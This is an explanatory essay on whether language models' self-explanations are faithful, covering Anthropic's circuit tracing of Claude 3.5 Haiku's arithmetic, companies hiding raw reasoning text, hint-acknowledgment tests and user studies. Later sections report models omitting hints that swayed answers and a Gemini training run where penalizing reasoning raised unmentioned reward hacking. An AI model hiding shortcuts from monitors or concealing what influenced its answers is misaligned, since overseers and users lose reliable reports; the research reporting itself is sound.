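A user can ask a model how it reached an answer, but she usually has nothing to compare its self-explanation with. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers had also traced how the model produced 95, and the steps they found differed from this schoolbook method.

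### Two routes to 95

Inside the model, one group of features estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed a feature for sums near 92. Other features dealt only with the last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 9 fed one for adding a 6 and a 9, which fed a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither route gives the answer alone. Numbers such as 85, 95 and 105 all end in 5, but only 95 is close to 92. The estimate could be wrong by almost 5 in either direction and still single out the right number. Each route raises the probability of the outputs that fit it, and 95 fits both. The model doesn't look for the nearest candidate in a separate step. The rough estimate also replaces the carried 1, because the tens digits alone (3 + 5 = 8) would suggest 85.

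The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explain why the model needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose that a feature tried to recognize a sum of 5 directly, with an input u from the first number and an input v from the second. Whatever values training gives them,

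[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. An intermediate step that recognizes particular pairs of digits solves the problem.

### A copy made of readable parts

Single neurons rarely have one meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues did not trace the sum through the model's own neurons. They trained a second network to imitate the MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer that process one position of the text at a time. This network, a cross-layer transcoder, consists of features. If x is the list of numbers at a position when it enters a layer, feature i of that layer computes

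aᵢ = g(wᵢ·x),

where g gives zero up to a threshold and leaves larger numbers unchanged. The feature can then contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. The network's prediction for the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ(ℓ),

summed over all features in layer ℓ or below. Training makes the predictions as close as possible to the real MLP outputs while penalizing active features, much as for a sparse autoencoder. The difference is that an autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts what comes out of an MLP from what goes in. Its features therefore stand for steps in a computation.

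The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues call a model that uses such features in place of its MLPs a replacement model. In their best result, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. That result was for a small research model with 18 layers. Haiku's transcoder had almost twice the reconstruction error (21.7% against 11.5%). The test also excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

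A copy that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers make a local replacement model for each prompt. They hold the attention weights and some scaling factors at the values the original model computed for that prompt. At every layer and position, they also add the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output. The local copy then gives the same answer as the original, but only on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this research, points out that the match is exact because the added terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features explain the answer.

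### From millions of arrows to a few boxes

The researchers then draw the local copy as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the added differences, which they call error nodes. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t),

where w(s→t) is the change in t's input for each unit of s. With the attention weights fixed, these effects simply add up, so the arrows into a feature account for all of its input.

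Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on the feature for sums ending in 5. It contributes 2. If that feature's total input is 2.5 and the remaining 0.5 comes from an error node, the 6-and-9 feature supplies 80% of the input. If the feature for sums ending in 5 then supplies half the input to the output "95", the influence of the 6-and-9 feature along this path is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To count every path, the researchers put the shares (ignoring plus and minus signs) into a matrix A and calculate

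B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The powers of A stand for paths of one arrow, two arrows, three arrows and so on, and I is the identity matrix.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones, which together account for about 80% of that influence. It then prunes the arrows between them in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues chose the cut-off by hand, call it arbitrary, and show its effect using a prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score in the table measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from nodes that the graph explains.

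| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

People then label the features by hand and group those that play the same role into "supernodes". In an acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters, so the three are combined into one supernode. The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, so the groups depend partly on what the researcher wants to show.

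Addition is unusual because designers can check the feature labels completely. For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues plotted its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature that depends on last digits appears as a regular grid. The plots exposed many mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary example texts. For instance, they had thought a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 represented any sum ending in 5. No such plot exists for a feature labelled "harmful request", and they expect labels for features like that to be worse.

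### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the copy, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. They set each group of features to the negative of its normal value. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although the same logic (6 + 6 = 12) would predict 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into such numbers. More importantly, the rough estimate stayed mostly intact when they suppressed the last-digit features, and suppressing the rough features did not affect the last-digit route.

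Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6-and-9 feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. One example was a list of references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who labeled the feature from the single prompt "36+59" would have missed this use.

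The tests are only partly independent of the graph. A feature's effect on its direct neighbour is almost certain to match the arrow, because both follow from the same fixed weights. Only effects further along, especially on the final answer, could prove the graph wrong. The researchers also usually chose the layer where a change had the most effect. In broader tests on the 18-layer model, the copy and the original responded to a change in much the same way one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

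Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. The cases in their paper are the successes, and even in these, they write, their account covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the reply about carrying reveals

Haiku's reply describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, and a user can follow it to check that 95 is right. But it doesn't accurately describe how the model got the answer, so it could mislead her about what errors to expect. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, while a model that overestimates the size of the sum could get 105.

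Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model had a true account available and withheld it, so the inaccuracy doesn't make the reply a lie. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, but it learns to do sums because training adjusts its weights until the answers are correct. Nothing in this process forces its explanations to match its computations. This hypothesis is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They computed a graph for the answer 95 in the conversation and found the same features as in the bare sum, but they did not trace how the model came to write the words about carrying.

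Even if Haiku had added by the schoolbook method, its description would not have proved much, because it could have learned the same sentence from the same human texts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an accurate self-report as introspection only if it meets further conditions. One is that the report must depend causally on the internal state it describes. In the paper's example, a model fails this condition when it correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training.

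In choice blindness experiments, people similarly explain choices they did not make, often without noticing that their choice was switched. Šekrst and Geld note that the researchers could detect this only because they had a separate record of the original choice. The attribution graph provides a separate record of Haiku's computation, but ordinary users don't have one.

One small model's answer to one kind of question cannot show that self-explanations are always wrong, and training can improve some of them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues asked models how heavily they weighed different considerations when making choices. After the models were trained on examples of accurate reports, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in another, on subjects absent from the training.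 But the experiment tested reports about stable tendencies, whereas a user who asks how a model added 36 and 59 wants to know about a single computation.

Reports on single events look worse. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers sometimes altered a model's activations and asked it whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, gave the same answer every time, whether or not they had altered anything. But its confidence in that answer tended to be lower when they had, and distinguished the two cases somewhat better than chance (0.647 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The model's output therefore contained some information about the change that its stated answer did not. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports something related in Claude. The model can report on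 and reason with a small set of representations, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically outside that set.

### Does a model ever carry the 1?

The graph for 36 + 59 contains no step that looks like carrying, but part of the computation lies in error nodes, so this is weaker evidence against a carry than it seems. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) looked for a carry directly in another model by training probes (small classifiers) on its activations for sums of three-digit numbers. By layer 19, the probes detected with almost perfect accuracy whether a sum involved a carry.

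A successful probe doesn't show that the model carries. Whether 36 + 59 needs a carry follows from the digits 6 and 9, so a probe may be able to compute it from activations that represent those digits. Experiments that change the activations can mislead too. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, swapping activations between sums with and without a carry at first seemed to reveal a "carry the one" variable in the middle layers. But in those examples the carry always went together with the tens digit of the answer. With random pairs of sums, which broke this link, the result was "a total failure".

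In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) ran a stricter test on Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Probes could read the carry here too. Dalton then tried to change it in 64 pairs of sums, chosen so that a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Replacing activations directly never produced the expected answer. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap produced it in 12.5% of cases in the fully trained version and 1.6% in an earlier one. The model therefore contained information about the carry, but Dalton found no part of it that used this information as a person would. The interventions may also have failed because they targeted the wrong place or used the wrong method.

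Dalton calls the evidence from Anthropic's paper suggestive rather than definitive, which seems right for any claim that Haiku never carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found signs in other models that attention first gathers the carry information and the MLPs then refine it. Anthropic's graphs treated attention as fixed, so they could have missed part of such a process. The interventions do support the narrower claim that the rough estimate and the last-digit route drive Haiku's answer, and its reply mentions neither.

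### The researchers' graph and the public picture

Researchers explore the finding in an interactive graph, where they can click on a node to see the texts that activate its feature, follow the arrows in and out, and build their own supernodes. Even a pruned graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained user can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get an overall picture in one or two hours, but that the interface takes time to learn. Their paper therefore also has simpler diagrams of labelled boxes, which they call "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

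Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the public an even simpler version of the sum, under the heading "Mental math". One figure shows the parallel paths and another shows the model's reply about carrying. The text describes one path that approximates the answer and another that determines the last digit. The details changed between versions, as shown below.

| Detail | Interactive graph and papers | Public post |
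|---|---|---|
| Error nodes | Nodes without a meaning, wherever the transcoder falls short | Not mentioned; a general caveat says the method captures only a fraction of the computation |
| Pruned paths | A stated cut-off, which readers can compare with others | Not mentioned |
| Manual grouping | Supernodes that researchers can open and question | Not mentioned |
| Number of paths | Three in *Circuit Tracing*, including one of middling precision | Two |
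| The copy | Arrows belong to a replacement model | Paths belong to Claude |
| Tests on this sum | Results for each group of features | None, though the post describes tests for other examples |

Most of these omissions do a lay reader little harm. She still learns that the model approximated the sum, worked out the last digit separately and described a different method, and the interventions support all three points. A list of error nodes would not help her. The post is even more careful than the research paper about the cause of the mismatch. It says the mismatch "may reflect" how the model learned to explain sums, whereas the paper states this explanation as a fact.

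She could still misjudge how complete and how typical the picture is. A few boxes joined by arrows look like a finished diagram, and the "Mental math" text doesn't mention that anything is missing. The caveats come earlier in the post, so anyone who sees only the figure will miss them. The caveats also omit the estimate that the method works on about a quarter of prompts. A reader could easily believe Anthropic can produce such a picture for any answer, including the one her bank or doctor received. One sentence beside the figure, with that estimate and the words "part of the computation", would prevent both misunderstandings.

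PC Gamer's *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work* made a different mistake. It said the research helps to explain why chatbots are "terrible with numbers", but Haiku got every two-digit sum in the experiment right, and Anthropic's post says that Claude adds correctly. The writer seems to have mistaken an unfamiliar method for a faulty one. The accuracy figure might have prevented this, though more technical detail probably would not have.

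The public figure would be less useful to a designer. Its box for a rough estimate stands for several features of varying precision, but the figure doesn't show which features these are or in which layers they act. From it, she could not repeat the intervention that changed 95 to 98, let alone repair a model that added wrongly.

### Circuit tracing since 2025

In 2025, only Anthropic could trace Claude, but outsiders soon had tools for open models. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released the Circuit Tracer library, which at first supported one small model each from Google and Meta. According to Neuronpedia, the library later added support for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and people can use it on the Neuronpedia website without writing code. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. Training them still takes a lot of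 computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with two billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with nine billion.

Free software doesn't make the graphs useful to everyone. Orgad and colleagues name technical complexity as a separate barrier, since using such methods requires understanding a model's internals and knowing specialized libraries.

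The AI company Goodfire tested the method on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. Its *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* largely confirms the approach but suggests that the graph can represent the mechanism differently from earlier accounts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the open-source library to look for planning in other models. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used the shape of a graph as a sign that a step in a model's reasoning is wrong, which doesn't require a person to read the graph.

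Researchers have made the most progress on attention. The original graphs show what information attention moved, but not why. When Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that responds to the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to investigate further to find three features that seem to be active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) added an account of where attention comes from. By spring 2026, Neuronpedia offered graphs that include attention, using methods from the research group OpenMOSS.

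Language models have also taken over some of the manual grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to form supernodes with less human labour. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model label the features and group them. The researchers call this grouping naive because it ignores each feature's layer and position and the arrows between features. They tested it on only one model and a limited set of tasks.

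The copy itself has proved harder to improve. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reported that a full replacement model matches the original on about 50% of prompts. And a better match might not mean a better explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post from February 2026, shows why with a toy model whose workings its researchers knew. Suppose that A activates B in one layer and B activates C in the next. A cross-layer feature for A can write its effect on C directly into the later layer, so the copy no longer needs a feature for B. Training favors this shortcut because it reduces the penalty on active features without changing the output. The graph then omits B and shows A leading directly to C.

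The post found preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models, where different kinds of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had themselves warned of this risk. On a question about Copenhagen and Denmark, their cross-layer graph merged a chain of seven steps shown in the layer-by-layer version. The shorter graph is easier for both audiences to read, but the transcoder may have removed the failed step that a designer is looking for. For 36 + 59, the interventions confirm that the last-digit features affect the answer, but they don't rule out further steps between those features and the 95.

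## Reasoning text: what users see and what developers read

When Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it had added 36 and 59, it had already given its answer. Many newer models write a long text before answering, in which they try approaches, find mistakes and start again. This reasoning text is a better candidate for an explanation than a description written afterwards, because it is part of the calculation and an early step can change the answer. But the answer doesn't have to depend on the text. The answer may have been fixed from the start, or a remark in the question may have influenced it without appearing in the text.

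A designer can search a model's reasoning text for signs of cheating or confusion, and a user can follow it to see whether the argument holds. Several companies give the two groups different versions of the text.

### Why OpenAI kept the original to itself

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI kept the original hidden. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), gave the reasons. If the hidden text was faithful and legible, OpenAI could use it to "read the mind" of the model, for example to look for signs that it was manipulating a user. This required the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the text to comply with company policy or to suit users. As a result, the text might contain things the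 company did not want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It admitted that the decision had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them partly by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer.

Willison (2024) objected the same day in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Developers who built software on o1 paid for reasoning tokens they could not see, and OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for a request suited to the model. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their models on the reasoning text. He wrote that hiding the details "feels like a big step backwards" for a developer who wants to know how a model handled a complicated prompt.

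OpenAI's argument about monitoring is a good reason to leave the text untrained but not to hide it, since a company could publish the raw text without improving it. The reasons to hide it are the other concerns, embarrassing content and copying by rivals. Publication would, however, tempt the company to tidy the text up when customers complained. OpenAI's position was also less clear than it sounds. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, which looks a lot like training policy into the reasoning. Perhaps OpenAI meant only that it did not grade the text for compliance afterwards.

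The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, shows users the full reasoning text of its model DeepSeek-R1. Because the model's weights are public, outsiders can also run it themselves. This is partly why R1 appears in much of the research on reasoning text.

Most of the large American developers followed OpenAI. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all showed users what seemed to be summaries of the reasoning. Paying developers may get even less. Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, which uses Gemini 3.8 Flash as its example, says that developers receive only the final output unless they switch on "thought summaries". OpenAI does provide the full reasoning text for some models whose weights it publishes, such as the two described in its *Technical report Research Preview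 of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which label content according to a customer's policy. In practice, people can usually read the original reasoning of a model they can download, but not of one they can use only through a developer's service.

A summary adds another possible source of error. If a user finds nothing suspicious in it, she cannot tell whether the reasoning was sound or the summary left the problem out.

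### Planting a hint in the question

To find out whether reasoning text mentions what influenced an answer, researchers need a case where they know the influence, so they create one. They put a multiple-choice question to the model, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

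acknowledgment rate = (switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

Suppose a hint changes 30 out of 100 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30. The acknowledgment rate is 40%. The other 70 questions are not counted because the hint did not influence their answers.

The approach goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, they added cues to tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. These included cues such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, or a pattern in the position of the correct options. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

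In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason. They used exam questions from many subjects and graduate-level science questions, with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and an answer given away by a grading program. By Young's account, when a hint influenced an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign of openness. Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. When this training led a model to rely more on hints, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

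Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. So the low figures from 2025 do not hold for reasoning models in general.

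Acknowledgment rates also varied with the kind of hint, so a single rate describes a model poorly. The models acknowledged appeals to consistency in 35.5% of cases and appeals to the user's opinion in 53.9%, the two lowest rates. A chatbot user who writes "I think it's B, but could you check?" is giving the second kind of hint. If the model agrees because of what she wrote, there is nearly an even chance that this influence won't appear in its reasoning. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

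The rates also depend on who or what judges the texts. Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in the form of a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to tests that alter a question and compare the answers. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a change as small as a missing comma can alter its prediction. Young used settings that should make a model repeat its answers, which deals with the first problem but not the second. But a missing comma would not push answers towards the hinted option in particular, so the objection is weaker for hint tests than for tests that delete words. A more serious limitation is that the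 hint test covers only influences that somebody thought to plant. A model could acknowledge every hint and still not mention what influenced its answer to an ordinary question.

In Young's keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained words acknowledging the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence but systematically suppress it in their output. The keyword counts don't establish suppression, because an answer is much shorter than the reasoning and may leave out the hint along with nearly everything else. A keyword can also appear in a text that never says the hint made a difference. But even if both numbers are rough, someone who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgments. OpenAI's promise to carry useful ideas over into the answer wouldn't help much, because a company wouldn't think to include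 an admission like "I went along with your guess."

### Google's misplaced penalty

Some designers argue that they don't need reasoning text to be fully faithful. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers propose assessing how well an observer can use the text to identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. The text can omit most of the calculation and still reveal that the model plans to cheat.

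This standard suits designers better than users. A designer can have a program read thousands of texts, and the program is valuable to her if it catches most of the cheating, whereas a user wants to know about the one answer in front of her. But even the designer's more modest use depends on the model continuing to write about its cheating, and Google discovered by accident that training can easily change that.

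The accident involved reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

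During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. A designer who tracked only the words would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then every 100 shortcuts at the start had become 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones had grown from 11 to 46.

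This could happen without the model intending to deceive, because training makes whatever scored well more likely. Reasoning text can avoid a penalty on suspicious wording if the model solves the task honestly, or if it takes the shortcut but writes about something else. The second way also keeps whatever reward the shortcut earns. Where honest solutions are difficult, training can therefore make the shortcut more common and mentions of it rarer.

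Google also did a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty likely caused the change. We can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be elsewhere. According to *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, earlier research found mixed results on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning text less useful for monitoring.

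Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same risk arises if a company trains the text to be polite, tidy or reassuring for customers, because a model can learn to leave out whatever readers dislike without changing what it does. This is the best argument for leaving the original alone and producing a separate summary that is pleasant for users to read. The accident doesn't settle whether users should also be allowed to see the original, since the damage came from training on the text, not from showing it to anyone.

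Leaving the reasoning text alone during training may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues trained models by rewarding results, and the hints the models had learned to exploit were mentioned in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Models may also come to do less of their reasoning in words. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. If the report is right, designers will have to rely more on methods that read activations, and a summary for users will cover less of what happened.

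### Whether readers catch more mistakes

Willison and others who want to see the reasoning assume it would help them judge the answer. Palod and colleagues tested this with high school graduates, using physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

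Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning text, a summary of it by a second model, an argument by a third model that the answer was correct, or arguments by that third model for and against the answer. The table gives percentages. Half of the answers were wrong, so the figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns.

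| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Full reasoning text | 76.0 | 55.2 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers don't quite support this. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. People who read it accepted right answers about 21 points more often than wrong ones, the same margin as with the two-sided arguments. They also say that reasoning texts increased false trust, which they define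 as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% among those who read the reasoning.

Readers made different kinds of mistakes with the two displays. Those who saw the reasoning text still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the two-sided arguments look like the better choice for a doctor, who has more to fear from accepting a wrong answer than from rejecting a right one. But each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgments, and chance could explain the difference between 55% and 47%. The summary, which most users of commercial chatbots get, was hardly better than no explanation.

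The most helpful display also depended on the reader. People familiar with a problem seemed to benefit most from the reasoning text or its summary, while those who doubted they could solve it did best with the two-sided arguments. Participants rated the reasoning text and the summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though these were the only displays based on text the model wrote while working toward that answer.

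*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted various kinds of error into reasoning texts and asked people whether they noticed an error, how far they agreed with the model's output and how much they trusted it. Agreement was the strongest influence on trust, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more and trusted more also found fewer errors. This is a correlation, so trust may have made readers less careful, or readers who missed the error may have had no reason to lose trust. Either explanation weakens the case for relying on users to check the model.

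Users may not notice unfaithful explanations. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. A reader can't tell from a single response which kind of explanation it contains. If the prompt included a hint, a designer can run the question again without it and compare the responses.

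A clearer layout might at least help users find mistakes in the argument. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares ways of presenting reasoning by measuring whether people can identify what each step does, find the step where an error began, and adjust their trust to the evidence they can see. It cites earlier findings that people check an answer only when checking takes little effort. Raw reasoning text with thousands of words and several false starts takes a lot of effort to check, so publishing it would help outside researchers more than it would help most users.

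### Arguments to check

Given all these problems, one could tell third parties to ignore what models write about their own answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues think that would waste something useful, and explanations in plain language have in any case become the most common kind in research on large language models outside computer science. Their position is that self-explanations, including reasoning text, are highly plausible and questionably faithful but can still help people make decisions. They doubt the faithfulness for three reasons:

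- A model has no access to the process that produced its output.
- Asking for an explanation may change the decision.
- Models tend to flatter users and to invent things.

One suggestion is to treat the texts as arguments that a person can evaluate. A model might give a doctor the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor would decide. Different models could also argue for different views. Another suggestion is to use a language model to translate the results of a faithful but technical method into sentences that a layperson understands.

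Yet they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that usefulness complements faithfulness without replacing it. This seems to contradict their first suggestion, because the doctor should then disregard any of the model's arguments whose faithfulness is in doubt.

The contradiction mostly disappears if we separate claims about the patient from claims about the model. "The patient's heart tracing is abnormal" is true or false regardless of what happened inside the model. Once the doctor has checked the tracing, she can safely act on that claim, even if it played no part in the model's recommendation. "I recommended this because of the tracing" is a claim about the model, and she has no way to check it. The concession is right for claims like this, but it is too broad because it also covers claims about the patient. The experiment by Palod and colleagues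 offers some support. A different model wrote the two-sided arguments, so they could not have been faithful accounts of how R1 reached its answers, yet the people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

Treating a text as an argument works only for readers who can check it. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves observe that a patient may find technical terms convincing where a doctor would recognize flawed reasoning. Even a doctor can check only the claims she is given. Those claims may all be true while the text leaves out the decisive fact, and checking them would not reveal the omission.

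Some decisions also depend on claims about the model. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. At first it uses a simple score:

score = 1 (abnormal heart tracing) + 1 (elevated troponin) + ½ (age over 65) − 1 (clear cause other than the heart)

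A clinic scores its patients and sends those with 2 or more points to a specialist. One patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing scores 1½. A blood test then shows elevated troponin, a protein used to detect heart damage. This raises the score to 2½, and everyone at the clinic can see that the test changed the decision. Later the clinic switches to a chatbot, which recommends the specialist and gives sensible reasons. When the doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin were normal, the chatbot replies that this "depends on the overall picture".

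She could edit the record and ask again, but she would learn about only one change in one patient, whereas from the score she learns about all of them. Pafla and colleagues invented the scene, and it favours the simple rule because they don't ask which system makes better decisions. Self-explanations may also be of some use for predicting the effect of a change. Mayne and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that they help predict a model's behaviour, though a better-than-chance prediction is still much less than the clinic had with its score.

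The plain-language layer has to make claims about the model, so the concession applies fully to it. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this and warn that a language model may over-interpret the technical results, leave parts out or invent causes. They recommend restricted prompts, a fixed output format and a step that checks the text. That step can catch a sentence that misreports the results, but it cannot supply what the method leaves out. For the review "not bad", the sentence "The word 'not' counted in favour of a positive verdict" would report the Shapley values correctly and pass the check, but it would hide the interaction between the two words, as the colours did.

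Herrewijnen and colleagues go furthest when they suggest that self-explanations could help developers, regulators and affected people audit and contest decisions that a model makes on its own. They add that the texts alone would not be enough in fully autonomous, high-stakes uses, and they did not test any of their proposals. When a model decides on its own, nobody weighs its argument before the decision takes effect, and afterwards people usually want to know what the model relied on. An applicant who gets a well-written argument for her refusal can point out that it gives the wrong income, but she can't learn from it whether the model would have accepted her at a different address.

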